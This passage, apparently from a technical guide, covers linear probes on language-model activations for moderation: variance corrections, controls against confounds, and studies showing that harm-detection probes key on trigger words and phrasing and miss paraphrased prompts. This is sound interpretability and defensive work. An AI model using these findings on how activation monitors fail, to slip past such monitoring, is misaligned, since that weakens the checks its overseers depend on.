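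They then tested the directions on 20 short texts for each side of each concept. Without the division, the separation between the two sides collapsed or reversed sign over whole ranges of layers. This happened with all the probes for Gemma 3, which has a large share of its variance in one coordinate, and with the interest probe for Qwen2.5-7B. With the division, all 32 probes separated the texts in the right direction at their chosen layers, by 1.5 to 6.3 standard deviations. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose the layers using the same texts.

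In the two-coordinate example, a difference in y can reverse the sign of the score difference. If the direction is (2, 2) and the positive test texts average 2 higher on x but 4 lower on y than the negative ones, their average score is 4 lower (2 × 2 − 2 × 4 = −4). Such a difference is plausible in this study because the training texts were answers to questions and the test texts were short statements. A team that gets an AUROC well below 0.5 on a new source should consider this explanation before concluding that someone swapped the labels.

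The corrected probes also passed two tests of whether they track their concepts. A separate model judged which of two steered answers better expressed the concept, and did better than chance for every probe. Answers written with instructions to express the concept scored higher than answers written with the opposite instructions in all 32 cases, although one difference was not significant.

The self-reports did less well. Asking for a rating shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the same position after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the last answer shifted it just as much. Where the score and the ratings had a significant positive association, the score explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in the ratings when Martorell and Bianchi read it before the question and 13.6% when they read it afterwards. A moderation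 team that reads activations after an added question such as "Does this contain a threat?" should build its contrast set and set its threshold with the same question in place.

### Centring

The first correction is to subtract the average activation from every text's activation. This doesn't change a difference of means or the AUROC of a fixed linear probe, but it does affect cosine similarities, principal components and sparse autoencoders. For example, when Simon and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the protein-structure model AlphaFold3, setting the autoencoder's starting bias to the centre of the activations reduced the share of dead features at the start of training from 98% to under 5%.

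The average should come from activations on ordinary texts, read at the same layer and tokens as the probe. Centring on the contrast set instead would place the origin halfway between the averages of its two groups if they are equally large, and that point may be far from the average of real traffic.

Cosines can mislead even after centring. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) compared activations for the words "apple" and "orange" with those for photographs of the fruits in Gemma 3 4B, a model that processes text and images. They centred the words on the average of 100 other words and the images on a plain grey image. In the early and late layers, each word was more similar to photographs of its own fruit than to those of the other. In roughly layers 15 to 22, however, both words were more similar to white noise than to any of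 the photographs. They did not find the cause of this anomaly, which did not appear in another model, InternVL 3 8B. A team that scores by cosine should therefore check that meaningless inputs, such as random strings, score low.

### Scaling each coordinate

The next correction divides each coordinate by its spread. This takes almost no computation and works well when the dominant direction is a single outlier dimension. The tuned probes of Gao and colleagues, described earlier, include this step. If a probe has weights wⱼ and a constant b on the scaled coordinates, the equivalent values for the original activations are:

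weight on coordinate j = wⱼ / sⱼ

constant = b − Σ wⱼμⱼ / sⱼ

Here μⱼ and sⱼ are the average and spread of coordinate j. The deployed probe then needs no scaling step.

Their results are consistent with a benefit from scaling. Averaged over all layers, their tuned probes were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than raw differences of means, compared with four points at the best layers. One would expect a larger gap across all layers if some layers have dominant coordinates that distort the raw direction. However, the tuned probes also used a different formula and a fitted threshold, so the results do not isolate the effect of scaling.

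Scaling fails when many coordinates share the dominant direction. Suppose the model stores the same information as y + x and y − x. Both coordinates have a spread of about 10, so dividing by the spreads changes little, and the AUROC of the difference of means remains 0.56. Subtracting one coordinate from the other still recovers the concept, but a method that treats each coordinate separately cannot find this combination. The team can detect the problem by recomputing the first principal component after scaling. If that component still accounts for a large share of the variance, the dominant direction involves correlations between coordinates.

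### Removing the top components

A team can deal with such correlations by using the ablation formula from the previous section to remove each leading principal component from every activation.

In the example, deleting the first component removes y and restores the AUROC to 0.998, whether the model stores x and y separately or mixed together.

The main difficulty is choosing how many components to remove. *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* (2024) tested removal on classifiers that detect machine-written text from the activations of RoBERTa, BERT and Phi-2. Removing the first component made little difference. Removing the quarter of components with the most variance damaged performance for all three models, while removing components with low or average variance did not. Even one component can matter for some outputs, as it did for answer format in Liu and colleagues'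 experiment.

Deletion is also irreversible. If a deleted component contained part of the concept, no later step can recover it.

### Whitening

Whitening reduces the influence of high-variance components without deleting them. If U contains the principal components as columns and Λ contains their variances on its diagonal, the whitened activation is

z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ(x − μ)

The formula expresses each activation in terms of the principal components, then divides each component by its standard deviation. The resulting whitened components are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. A difference-of-means probe on whitened activations ranks texts in the same order as Fisher's discriminant.

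Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on three datasets in which an irrelevant property correlates with the label. They measured accuracy in the worst-performing group, such as waterbirds photographed on land when most waterbirds in the training data appear on water. On this bird dataset, whitening before a penalised logistic regression raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over scaling each coordinate. Scaling alone therefore lowered worst-group accuracy by about 10 points, which is a reason to test even simple corrections. Whitening also helped on a dataset of faces in which hair colour correlates with gender.

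The improvement was not significant on the only text dataset. The task was to decide how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and the irrelevant property was the presence of a negation word. Whitening moved the probe towards lower-variance directions, but accuracy in the worst group stayed about the same. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not lie along high-variance directions and may be needed for some of the correct answers. Whitening only protects against confounds with a large variance, and we can't assume that length or bluntness has a large variance in a particular classifier.

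The other risk is noise in the estimated variances. With few texts, some components appear to have almost no variance, and dividing by their tiny spreads greatly inflates them. Without a remedy, this problem is worst when there are about as many texts as coordinates, so about 768 texts is a poor sample size for BERT, which has 768 coordinates. Holstege and colleagues used a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts each estimated variance to reduce this error. A larger sample of unlabelled comments also helps, as it does for Fisher's discriminant.

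For sparse autoencoders, whitening is useful mainly when centring is not enough. In the genomic model Evo1, four of 4,096 components accounted for 99% of the variance. After centring, 73% of features were still dead at the start of training, but whitening revived them all. Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank of the activations, after normalising each token's vector, is below about 2% of the number of coordinates, which would be about 15 for a base BERT model.

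### The ridge penalty and the opposite failure

Correcting too strongly for variance causes the opposite problem. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number from activations by minimising the squared error. Along each principal component, the weight is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of texts and λ is the strength of the ridge penalty. With no penalty, the formula divides by the variance alone. A component with almost no variance can then get a huge weight from a tiny covariance, which may be only sampling error. With a very large penalty, the variance hardly matters, and the weights become proportional to the covariances. For a yes-or-no label, the first extreme gives the same direction as Fisher's discriminant and the second gives the difference of means.

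The two-coordinate example shows both failures if we add 100 meaningless coordinates, each with a spread of only 0.01. With 50 texts per group, the measured difference between the groups in each new coordinate is typically off by 0.002. Dividing that error by the coordinate's variance of 0.0001 gives a weight of 20, compared with 8 for x. The table shows what happens when a constant is added to every variance before dividing.

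| Constant added to each variance | Angle between the direction and x | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88° | 0.994 |
| 0.01 | 14° | 0.998 |
| 100 | 27° | 0.61 |

Without a constant, the probe detects threats almost perfectly, but its direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction in which threat moves activations. The probe gives each meaningless coordinate a large weight, but these coordinates vary so little that they hardly affect the score. Steering along the probe's direction would mostly change them. A constant of 0.01 is much larger than the variance of these coordinates and much smaller than the variance of x, so it corrects the direction while still keeping y from distorting the score. With a constant of 100, y dominates the score again.

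Using the covariance matrix to convert the uncorrected filter into a pattern would not solve this, because it returns the original difference of means, including the error of 2 along y.

Emneby and colleagues demonstrated the failure in Llama-2-7B. They used 8,000 prompts to train probes that predict people's birth years from activations at the last token of their names. To test a direction, they replaced the component along it in one person's activation with the value for someone born in another decade. If the model uses the direction, its predicted decade should move towards the second person's. They compared the results with those from distributed alignment search, which trains a direction on the outcomes of such interventions.

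| Direction | Prediction error of the probe | Error after intervention | Angle to the intervention-trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge penalty | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Trained on interventions | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

The unpenalised probe predicted birth years best on its training data, but intervening along its direction was no better than leaving the activation unchanged. Holding out a fifth of the data partly revealed this problem without an intervention. The unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28.

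Held-out data did not reveal the problem in their other experiment. A small transformer had learned to predict symbols from a process with three hidden states, and the probes predicted how likely each state was. On held-out sequences, the unpenalised probe's error was less than a tenth of the ridge probe's, yet steering with it had almost no effect on the output. A single component with almost no variance held over 90% of the probe's squared weight even when they used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling error cannot explain the result. A component can have a real, repeatable covariance with the target even though the model does not use it.

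The paper therefore recommends fitting probes with a range of penalties and choosing the penalty by the effect of an intervention. The best ridge direction in Llama put little weight on a top component with about 6,700 times its variance, so the chosen probes were not simply following variance. The evidence is limited to one large model, a toy model and probes for numerical targets, whereas most moderation probes use logistic regression on yes-or-no labels. Even the best directions left about half of the original intervention error in Llama.

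The right penalty therefore depends on the purpose of the probe. The weights on low-variance coordinates are harmless for detection as long as the AUROC does not drop on new sources, but they can invalidate the result when the probe is used for steering or comparing directions. The section on whether the classifier uses the concept describes what happens when researchers ablate corrected directions.

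### When removal deletes the signal

High-variance components are more likely to contain the concept after fine-tuning. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, removed the top 12 components from BERT and RoBERTa before and after training the models to judge how similar two sentences are. The table gives the rank correlation between the models' and human judgements, multiplied by 100.

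| Model | Original activations | Centred, top 12 components removed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 54.1 | 69.2 |
| BERT after fine-tuning | 84.4 | 82.1 |
| RoBERTa before fine-tuning | 34.0 | 66.0 |
| RoBERTa after fine-tuning | 81.1 | 79.7 |

Removing the dominant directions helped a great deal before fine-tuning and did some harm afterwards. Rajaee and Pilehvar conclude that fine-tuning concentrates information about the task in those directions. As further evidence, they removed the 700 of 768 components with the least variance from the fine-tuned models. BERT's score fell only to 82.9, so the remaining 68 components were nearly sufficient. RoBERTa's score fell to 78.6, a slightly larger drop than from removing its top 12 components, so the top 12 mattered less in RoBERTa than in BERT.

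The pattern is more extreme in classifiers. In *Emergent Properties of Finetuned Language Representation Models* (2019), five principal components of BERT's classification token were enough to come within about one percentage point of full accuracy on three tasks, including film reviews and news topics. The number of leading components whose share of the variance grew during fine-tuning roughly matched the number of categories, so in a two-category classifier the first one or two components are the ones to suspect. Even a single coordinate can be enough to classify the text, as in the threshold tests by Rudman and colleagues.

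Information about toxicity can itself be concentrated in a few components. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) reports that in a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, 28 of 4,096 components contained 90% of the information that separates toxic from safe texts. Deleting the top 30 components to clean up the activations would remove most of that information.

The most serious case is a dominant direction that encodes the classifier's own verdict, because keeping it can make a probe look much better than it is. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 comments, and 20 of the flagged comments are threats. A "threat score" that only copies the verdict ranks every threat above the 900 unflagged comments and level with the other 80 flagged ones. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (900 + 40)/980 = 0.96, although it does not separate threats from other flagged comments.

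Deleting the verdict direction would also remove part of the threat signal, because real threats are toxic. It is better to leave the activations intact and compare comments with similar verdicts. The team sorts the comments by the classifier's output before it is converted to a probability, then divides them into bands, for example ten of equal size. Within each band, the team calculates how often a threat gets a higher threat score than a non-threat. In a sufficiently narrow band, a score that only copies the verdict would rank the threat higher about half the time.

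The team can also use the same bands to improve the direction. Within each band, it subtracts the mean activation of the other comments from the mean activation of the threats. It then averages these differences, giving a band with p threats and q other comments a weight of pq/(p + q), so bands without threats get no weight. Differences in the verdict largely cancel. If nearly all threats fall in the top band, the team needs narrower bands there and more flagged comments that are not threats.

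Banding can introduce a confound of its own. A flagged comment that contains no threat probably contains something else that is toxic, such as an insult. Among flagged comments, those with threats may therefore be less likely to contain insults, even if threats and insults are unrelated across all traffic. A probe fitted within the band could learn to detect the absence of insults. Labelling insults as well and fitting both concepts with the joint regression described earlier reduces this risk.

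### Choosing a correction

The order below starts with the checks that can rule out a correction, because an unnecessary one adds risk without any benefit.

1. Decide whether the probe is for detecting the concept or for steering and comparing directions. This determines how to judge every later step.
2. Compute the raw difference of means and the version divided by the within-group variance. Compare their AUROCs on texts from a source outside the contrast set. If they are equally good and each is stable between two halves of the data, keep the raw version.
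3. Check whether any of the leading components follow the classifier's verdict. If one does, do not remove it or shrink it by whitening. Fit and evaluate the probe within bands of the verdict.
4. If no leading component follows the verdict, centre the activations and scale each coordinate by its within-group spread. Stop here if this restores the AUROC on the outside source.
5. If one component still dominates after scaling, use whitening with shrinkage or Fisher's discriminant with a constant added to the variances. Estimate the covariance from unlabelled traffic where possible.
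6. Try a wide range of ridge penalties. For detection, choose the one with the best AUROC on the outside source. For steering, choose the one whose intervention has the most accurate effect on the output.
7. Remove a component only if the tests in the previous section link it to something irrelevant, such as format, and if removing it improves results on the outside source.
8. If every version does well on texts like the training data and badly on the outside source, stop adjusting the formula. The contrast set probably contains a confound, and the team needs examples in which the concept and the confound occur separately.

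## Checking that a score tracks the concept

A concept direction can be stable, unaffected by outlier dimensions and accurate on new texts but still measure something other than the concept. The controls in this section test for that. Most either remove the concept from the task or change some other property of the texts, then compare the result with the probe's ordinary performance.

### Why held-out accuracy is weak evidence

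A linear probe can almost always separate two groups perfectly when there are fewer texts than coordinates, even if the labels are meaningless. If a team tossed a coin to decide which of 100 comments to call threats, some direction in a 768-coordinate space would still separate those comments from the rest.

Testing a probe on held-out texts exposes pure memorisation, because a probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss gets only about half of them right, but it does not expose confounds, because texts from the same collection usually share them. Suppose 90% of the threats in a collection contain a swear word, compared with 10% of the harmless comments. A probe that detects only swear words then has a held-out AUROC of 0.90. On traffic where swearing is equally common in threats and harmless comments, its AUROC is 0.5.

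Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured this problem in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, each on 50 images with the object and 50 without. All 148 probes separated their training images perfectly, but their average accuracy on new images was 81%.

They then trained a second probe for each object, using only images without that object. The positive examples were 50 images that the first probe had wrongly flagged. The second probes still detected the real objects with 74% accuracy, and their directions had an average cosine of 0.62 with the originals. Part of this similarity comes from the selection, since images that the first probe flags must lie towards the positive end of its direction, whatever that direction measures. The result shows that a probe's accuracy is weak evidence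 of what it measures, but it probably overstates how much the original probes relied on confounds.

The paper proposes three more direct measures of whether a probe matches its concept:

- Hard accuracy is the accuracy after replacing each image's background with a random one. It fell from 0.83 to 0.55 for standard probes, where guessing gives 0.50. Some of the drop may reflect the unnatural look of the edited images, because even probes trained on the objects' outlines reached only about 0.6.
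- The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions to the probe's score that come from the object itself. It was 0.16 for standard probes and 0.23 for those trained on outlines.
- Augmentation robustness measures how little the score changes when the image changes but the concept does not, for example after a horizontal flip. If Δz is the change in the activation and v is the concept direction scaled to length 1, it equals 1 minus the average of |v·Δz| / ‖Δz‖.

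Standard probes scored between 0.94 and 0.99 for robustness, but a random direction would also score close to 1, because it is almost at right angles to any given Δz. A high score is informative only for a probe that also detects the concept.

All three measures have counterparts for text. A team can move a threatening sentence into comments about other topics, calculate what share of the token scores falls on words people have marked as threatening, or change the spelling and capitalisation. Token scores are harder to interpret than scores for image regions because attention has copied information from the threatening words into the activations of neighbouring words.

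### Shuffled labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a control for probes that predict parts of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and each word kept its tag wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising words. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

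A linear probe on ELMo, an early language model, had an accuracy of 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer had accuracies of 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the second could memorise almost any set of tags, so its success is much weaker evidence that ELMo encodes the real ones. This is one reason to prefer linear probes.

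Current descriptions of control tasks often simplify the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. For a probe that scores whole texts, this means shuffling the labels among the comments, training the probe again and testing it on held-out comments. The shuffled AUROC should average 0.5 over many runs. With 50 test comments per class, single runs will mostly fall between 0.39 and 0.61. The probe passes if its AUROC with the real labels exceeds nearly all of the shuffled ones. If the shuffled runs average well above 0.5, the procedure has used the test labels, for example to choose the best layer.

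Each shuffle of the labels must repeat the whole procedure, including training the probe. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) simulated tests of whether a model had seen a benchmark during training. When there was no effect to detect, resampling the test items while keeping the probe fixed gave false alarms in up to 9% of cases, compared with 2% when the probe was retrained on shuffled labels.

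Shuffling labels among individual texts does not test memorisation as Hewitt and Liang's control did, because a held-out comment's random label is unrelated to the training data. Assigning random labels to whole templates, authors or sources restores that test. If the probe then predicts the random labels of held-out comments well, it can recognise where a comment came from, and its AUROC on the real labels may partly reflect the same ability. Holding out entire templates or sources should bring the control's AUROC back to 0.5.

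*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make the control task unnatural. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that control-task accuracy fell substantially when the activations came from an untrained model. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity is safest for comparing probes on the same activations.

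### Directions from content-free contrasts

The two groups of texts in a contrast set may differ in source or wording as well as in the concept. To measure how much this matters, a team can compute a control direction from texts that differ in the same incidental way but not in the concept. For example, if the threats came from comments that users had reported and the harmless examples came from ordinary traffic, the control direction would be the average activation for reported comments that turned out to be harmless minus the average for ordinary comments.

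The team then uses both directions to separate real threats from harmless comments. If the threat direction has an AUROC of 0.92 and the control direction 0.55, the difference in source explains little of the result. If the control direction reaches 0.88, most of the apparent ability to detect threats could come from recognising reported comments. Random directions, even from a covariance-matched null, are a weaker control because they aren't built to capture the difference in source. For probes applied to prompts, the control should also vary the wording around the text, because framing strongly affected the directions in Noël's study.

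*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) describes a score that passed this kind of check. It compares groups of 20 directions computed from sentences that express sentiment or political leaning with groups computed from neutral sentences about the same topics. Each group was scored on how well it captured the contrast between opposite sentences on a topic left out of the calculation. The groups computed from concept sentences scored higher in all 40 combinations of model, concept, layer and pooling, so the topics alone did not explain the result.

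Replacing a single word can test whether a probe's score depends on that word's meaning. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) paired prejudiced statements with versions negated by the word "not". In a control set, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". A probe that responds to the negation, rather than to any extra word, should do worse on the control. Across 16 models, the replacement lowered scores only for those that had consistently separated the original pairs. High accuracy on the negated pairs alone would not have shown which models' probes depended on the meaning of "not".

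### A classifier that sees only the words

Much harmful text contains unusual words, so a classifier may be able to find it without a language model. The usual baseline is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give less weight to words found in many texts. This baseline does not use word order or context. Variants count pairs of words or short sequences of characters, and the simplest baseline uses only the length of the text.

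*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it is more accurate than both a text-only classifier and always guessing the more common label. The paper reports the probe's margin over the stronger baseline. This margin is more informative than the probe's accuracy alone, provided that the baseline is trained and tested on the same texts as the probe.

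The results in *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) show why shuffled labels are not enough. Its probe chose among ten emotions with 63.6% accuracy, compared with 10.6% after the labels were shuffled. But TF-IDF reached 54.6%, and a probe on the model's initial token vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached 54.5%. The later layers therefore added about 9 points, and comparing the probe only with chance would greatly exaggerate their contribution.

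*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) gives clearer evidence that a probe's score tracks the concept. It compared an attention probe with several word-count classifiers, all trained on synthetic conversations. On separate evaluation datasets, the probe did significantly better than the best word-count classifier.

When a probe scores the same as a word-count baseline, the test set cannot show whether the probe detects only keywords or something more. A probe that beats the baseline may be detecting something else that word counts miss, such as a hostile tone, rather than the concept. Separating these possibilities requires texts in which the concept varies independently of surface features such as keywords and tone.

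### Pairs that change one thing

The most direct test changes either the concept or the surface and leaves the other alone. Four comments are enough to show how it works. Suppose a probe gives them these scores:

| Comment | Threat? | Alarming word? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post that again and I will kill you | Yes | Yes | 3.1 |
| Post that again and I will die laughing | No | Yes | 2.4 |
| Post that again and I will find you | Yes | No | 0.6 |
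| Post that again and I will mute you | No | No | 0.1 |

Adding a threat raises the score by an average of 0.6 (0.7 when there is an alarming word and 0.5 when there isn't), while adding an alarming word raises it by an average of 2.4. This probe would do well on a collection in which most threats contain words like "kill", but at a threshold of 1.5 it flags the joke and misses the veiled threat. A good probe's score would change a lot when a threat is added and only a little when an alarming word is added. A real test needs dozens of sets of examples like this one. The team can vary length, politeness or bluntness in the same way.

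*The Illusion of Intent* reports an extreme failure in probes for malicious requests. When the researchers removed the most predictive words, the AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, which means the probe went from ranking every malicious prompt above the harmless ones to ranking nearly all of them below. The drop shows that the probe depended strongly on those words, but the activations may still contain other information about intent.

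People need to check the pairs, because a bad pair can produce a high AUROC. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) describes a study in which 31 people gave 540 usable ratings to the pairs behind 17 concept directions. Only 66% of the rated pairs were clean. None of the ten rated pairs for moral valence was clean, because each contrasted good with bad instead of the concept's presence with its absence. No automatic measure of separation reveals this mistake, since a probe separates such opposites perfectly.

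### A second source

The last control applies the unchanged probe to texts that other people collected in a different way. The new source should differ from the first in the properties most likely to be confounds, such as platform, topic and style. The probe passes if its AUROC drops only slightly, while a large drop suggests that it relied on something specific to the first source.

A large drop can also mean that the two sources define the concept differently. For example, one dataset may count a hostile joke as a threat while the other doesn't. The team can usually find this out by reading a sample of the texts where the probe and the labels disagree. They can also train a new probe on part of the second source and test both probes on the rest. If the new probe does well and the old one does badly, the activations contain what the new labels describe, but the old probe's direction doesn't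 capture it.

The choice of harmless texts matters just as much. The second source needs harmless texts that resemble the harmful ones, because almost any harm probe can separate violent threats from cooking questions.

### Probes that learned phrasing and trigger words

*False Sense of Security* applies several of these controls to probes for malicious prompts. The probes are linear classifiers trained on the last token's activation at the last layer of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 chat models. The harmful examples came from public collections of malicious requests, and the harmless ones came mostly from Alpaca or Dolly, two collections of ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections.

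The probes performed much worse on prompts from new sources. Those trained on one collection of harmful prompts recognised between 0 and 43% of the prompts in two others, HarmBench and AdvBench. Simple classifiers based on word counts had already reached 84 to 100% accuracy on the original collections, and above 95% in most cases, so these test sets could not have shown whether the probes detected anything beyond vocabulary.

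The main experiment separated harmful content from the way the prompts were written. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for these cleaned prompts is "harmless". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts to remove the phrasing typical of the collections of malicious prompts. The table shows results for prompts from AdvBench with probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

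| Model | Accuracy on original prompts | Harmless cleaned prompts flagged | Flagged after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

Across all the collections tested, accuracy was 63 to 91 percentage points lower on the cleaned prompts than on the originals. This means that the probes flagged most of the harmless prompts written in the same style, not that they stopped detecting malicious requests.

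The paper identifies two kinds of pattern that the probes had learned. One is instructional phrasing, which the cleaned prompts kept and the paraphrases removed. The other is trigger words. The probes flagged 40 to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless but contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

The evidence about phrasing is incomplete. Paraphrasing made the probes correctly accept most of the harmless prompts, but so would a probe that accepts anything unlike its training attacks. The low detection rates on HarmBench and AdvBench suggest that some of these probes do this. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts too would have shown whether the probes still detected harm without the usual phrasing.

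The researchers conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, because they saw similar failures at three depths in the models and with three kinds of classifier. But all of these probes were trained on contrast sets in which the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so training did not penalise a probe for using style. The chat models classified 96.5 to 100% of the prompts correctly when asked directly, so they could make the distinction, but the relevant information may appear in their activations only after they are asked.

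### Probes that read more than words

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used a contrast set that makes keywords much less useful. XSTest also contains unsafe prompts built around the same alarming words as the safe ones, such as "How can I kill a person?" alongside the question about Python. It has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Tsatsos divided them into eight groups, keeping each kind of safe prompt with its unsafe counterparts, and tested each probe on a group it had not seen in training. Tsatsos chose the layer using only the training groups.

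The probes read activations from four base models, which are language models not yet trained as chat assistants. For every model, the probes did better in every group than the best text-only classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters and reached an AUROC of 0.728. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.508.

Tsatsos then trained the probes on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, which contains 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation classified as safe. The last two columns of the table use the probe's default threshold, a probability of 0.5.

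| Activations or text | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |

The probes' advantage over the text ranged from 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, but from 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench. The probes still ranked toxic prompts higher on average, but they flagged about a third of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

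A team that used an easier comparison, with harmless examples only from ordinary traffic, would have missed this and could have reported nearly perfect detection from the same probes. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, and their AUROC for toxic prompts against those instructions was between 0.944 and 0.998.

Tsatsos also applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model: a chat model, and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by further training on text written by a stronger model (distillation). The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

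As a control, Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated them by similar amounts, and the direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family. The safety direction's rotation was therefore not evidence that distillation had specifically altered the representation of harm. The size of the rotation also did not predict the change in AUROC, partly because movement at right angles to a probe's weights does not affect the probe's score.

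The threshold transferred less well than the ranking. On the distilled models, the probes flagged between 38 and 68% of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts, up from between 29 and 42%, although their AUROC on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042. Scores had probably risen for toxic and harmless prompts alike, which barely changes the ranking but puts more prompts above a fixed threshold. Changing the dataset had the opposite effect. On the base models, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. A team should reset and test its threshold whenever the model or the source of the texts changes.

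These results come from 450 training prompts and one default ridge penalty, so probes trained on more prompts or with a tuned penalty might do better. The OR-Bench labels also come from a moderation process, so some of the apparent errors may be prompts on which reasonable people would disagree.

### Why the two results are compatible

*False Sense of Security* suggests that probes rely on superficial patterns, while Tsatsos found that probes respond to more than words. The training data can explain most of the difference. In *False Sense of Security*, phrasing and vocabulary were enough to separate the harmful collections from the harmless ones, so the probes could classify the training examples without using anything else. In XSTest, alarming words occur in both classes, so a probe that relied on them would have made many errors in training.

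The results on OR-Bench fit this explanation. XSTest controls for particular words, but not for everything that makes a prompt sound dangerous. OR-Bench's harmless prompts deal with sensitive topics in other ways, and the probes' advantage over text-only classifiers was smaller on these. In both studies, probes flagged many harmless prompts that contained a kind of alarming content they had not been trained to ignore.

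Activations can contain information about harm that word counts miss, even when a particular probe makes little use of it. A team that adds examples to break the link between the concept and the confound needs test data from a new source, because data from the old source can no longer show whether the probe has merely learned the added examples.

### Which control exposes which confound

| Control | Sign of failure | What it exposes |
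|---|---|---|
| Shuffle labels among texts | Average AUROC is above 0.5 | Use of the test labels in training or in choosing a layer |
| Assign random labels to whole templates, authors or sources | AUROC is well above 0.5 | Recognition of where a text came from |
| Compute a direction from a content-free contrast | It detects the concept almost as well as the probe | Source, prompt wording or an added word |
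| Train a classifier on word counts or length | It matches the probe | Vocabulary, stock phrases or length |
| Change only the concept in a pair | The score hardly moves | Reliance on topic or other properties that both texts share |
| Change only the surface in a pair | The score moves as much as it does for the concept | Trigger words, instructional phrasing or bluntness |
| Apply the probe to a second source | It does badly, but a probe trained there does well | Properties specific to the first collection |
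| Keep the threshold on a new source or model | The share of harmless texts flagged changes sharply | A shift in scores that AUROC does not detect |

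## Checking that the classifier uses the concept

A probe can measure a concept well even if the concept doesn't affect the classifier's verdict. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* shows this with an image model trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds on photographs in which every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. After ordinary training, the model was only 51.6% accurate on its worst pairing of bird and background, because it relied on the background. Penalizing the influence of the background direction raised this figure to at least 93%. With three versions of the penalty, the original probe could still detect the background almost perfectly, although the classifier had largely stopped using it.

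To find out whether a moderation classifier uses the concept of threat, a team has to change the activations and see whether the verdict changes. It can test the effect of moving the activations slightly towards the concept, moving them further, or removing the concept from them. These tests apply when the probe and the classifier are separate.

### Sensitivity to a small step

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). Let h(a) be the classifier's score for "toxic", before conversion to a probability, as a function of the activation a at some layer. Let v be the concept direction, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity for a text x is

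S(x) = ∇h(a)·v

Here ∇h(a) is the gradient, so S(x) is the rate at which the toxic score rises as the activation moves towards the concept. The TCAV score is the share of texts in a category for which this rate is positive:

TCAV = number of texts with S(x) > 0 / number of texts

If four toxic comments have sensitivities of 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, the TCAV score is 0.75. The concept direction should be the pattern rather than the filter, because the filter can make a classifier appear sensitive to a concept it ignores, as in the earlier bluntness example.

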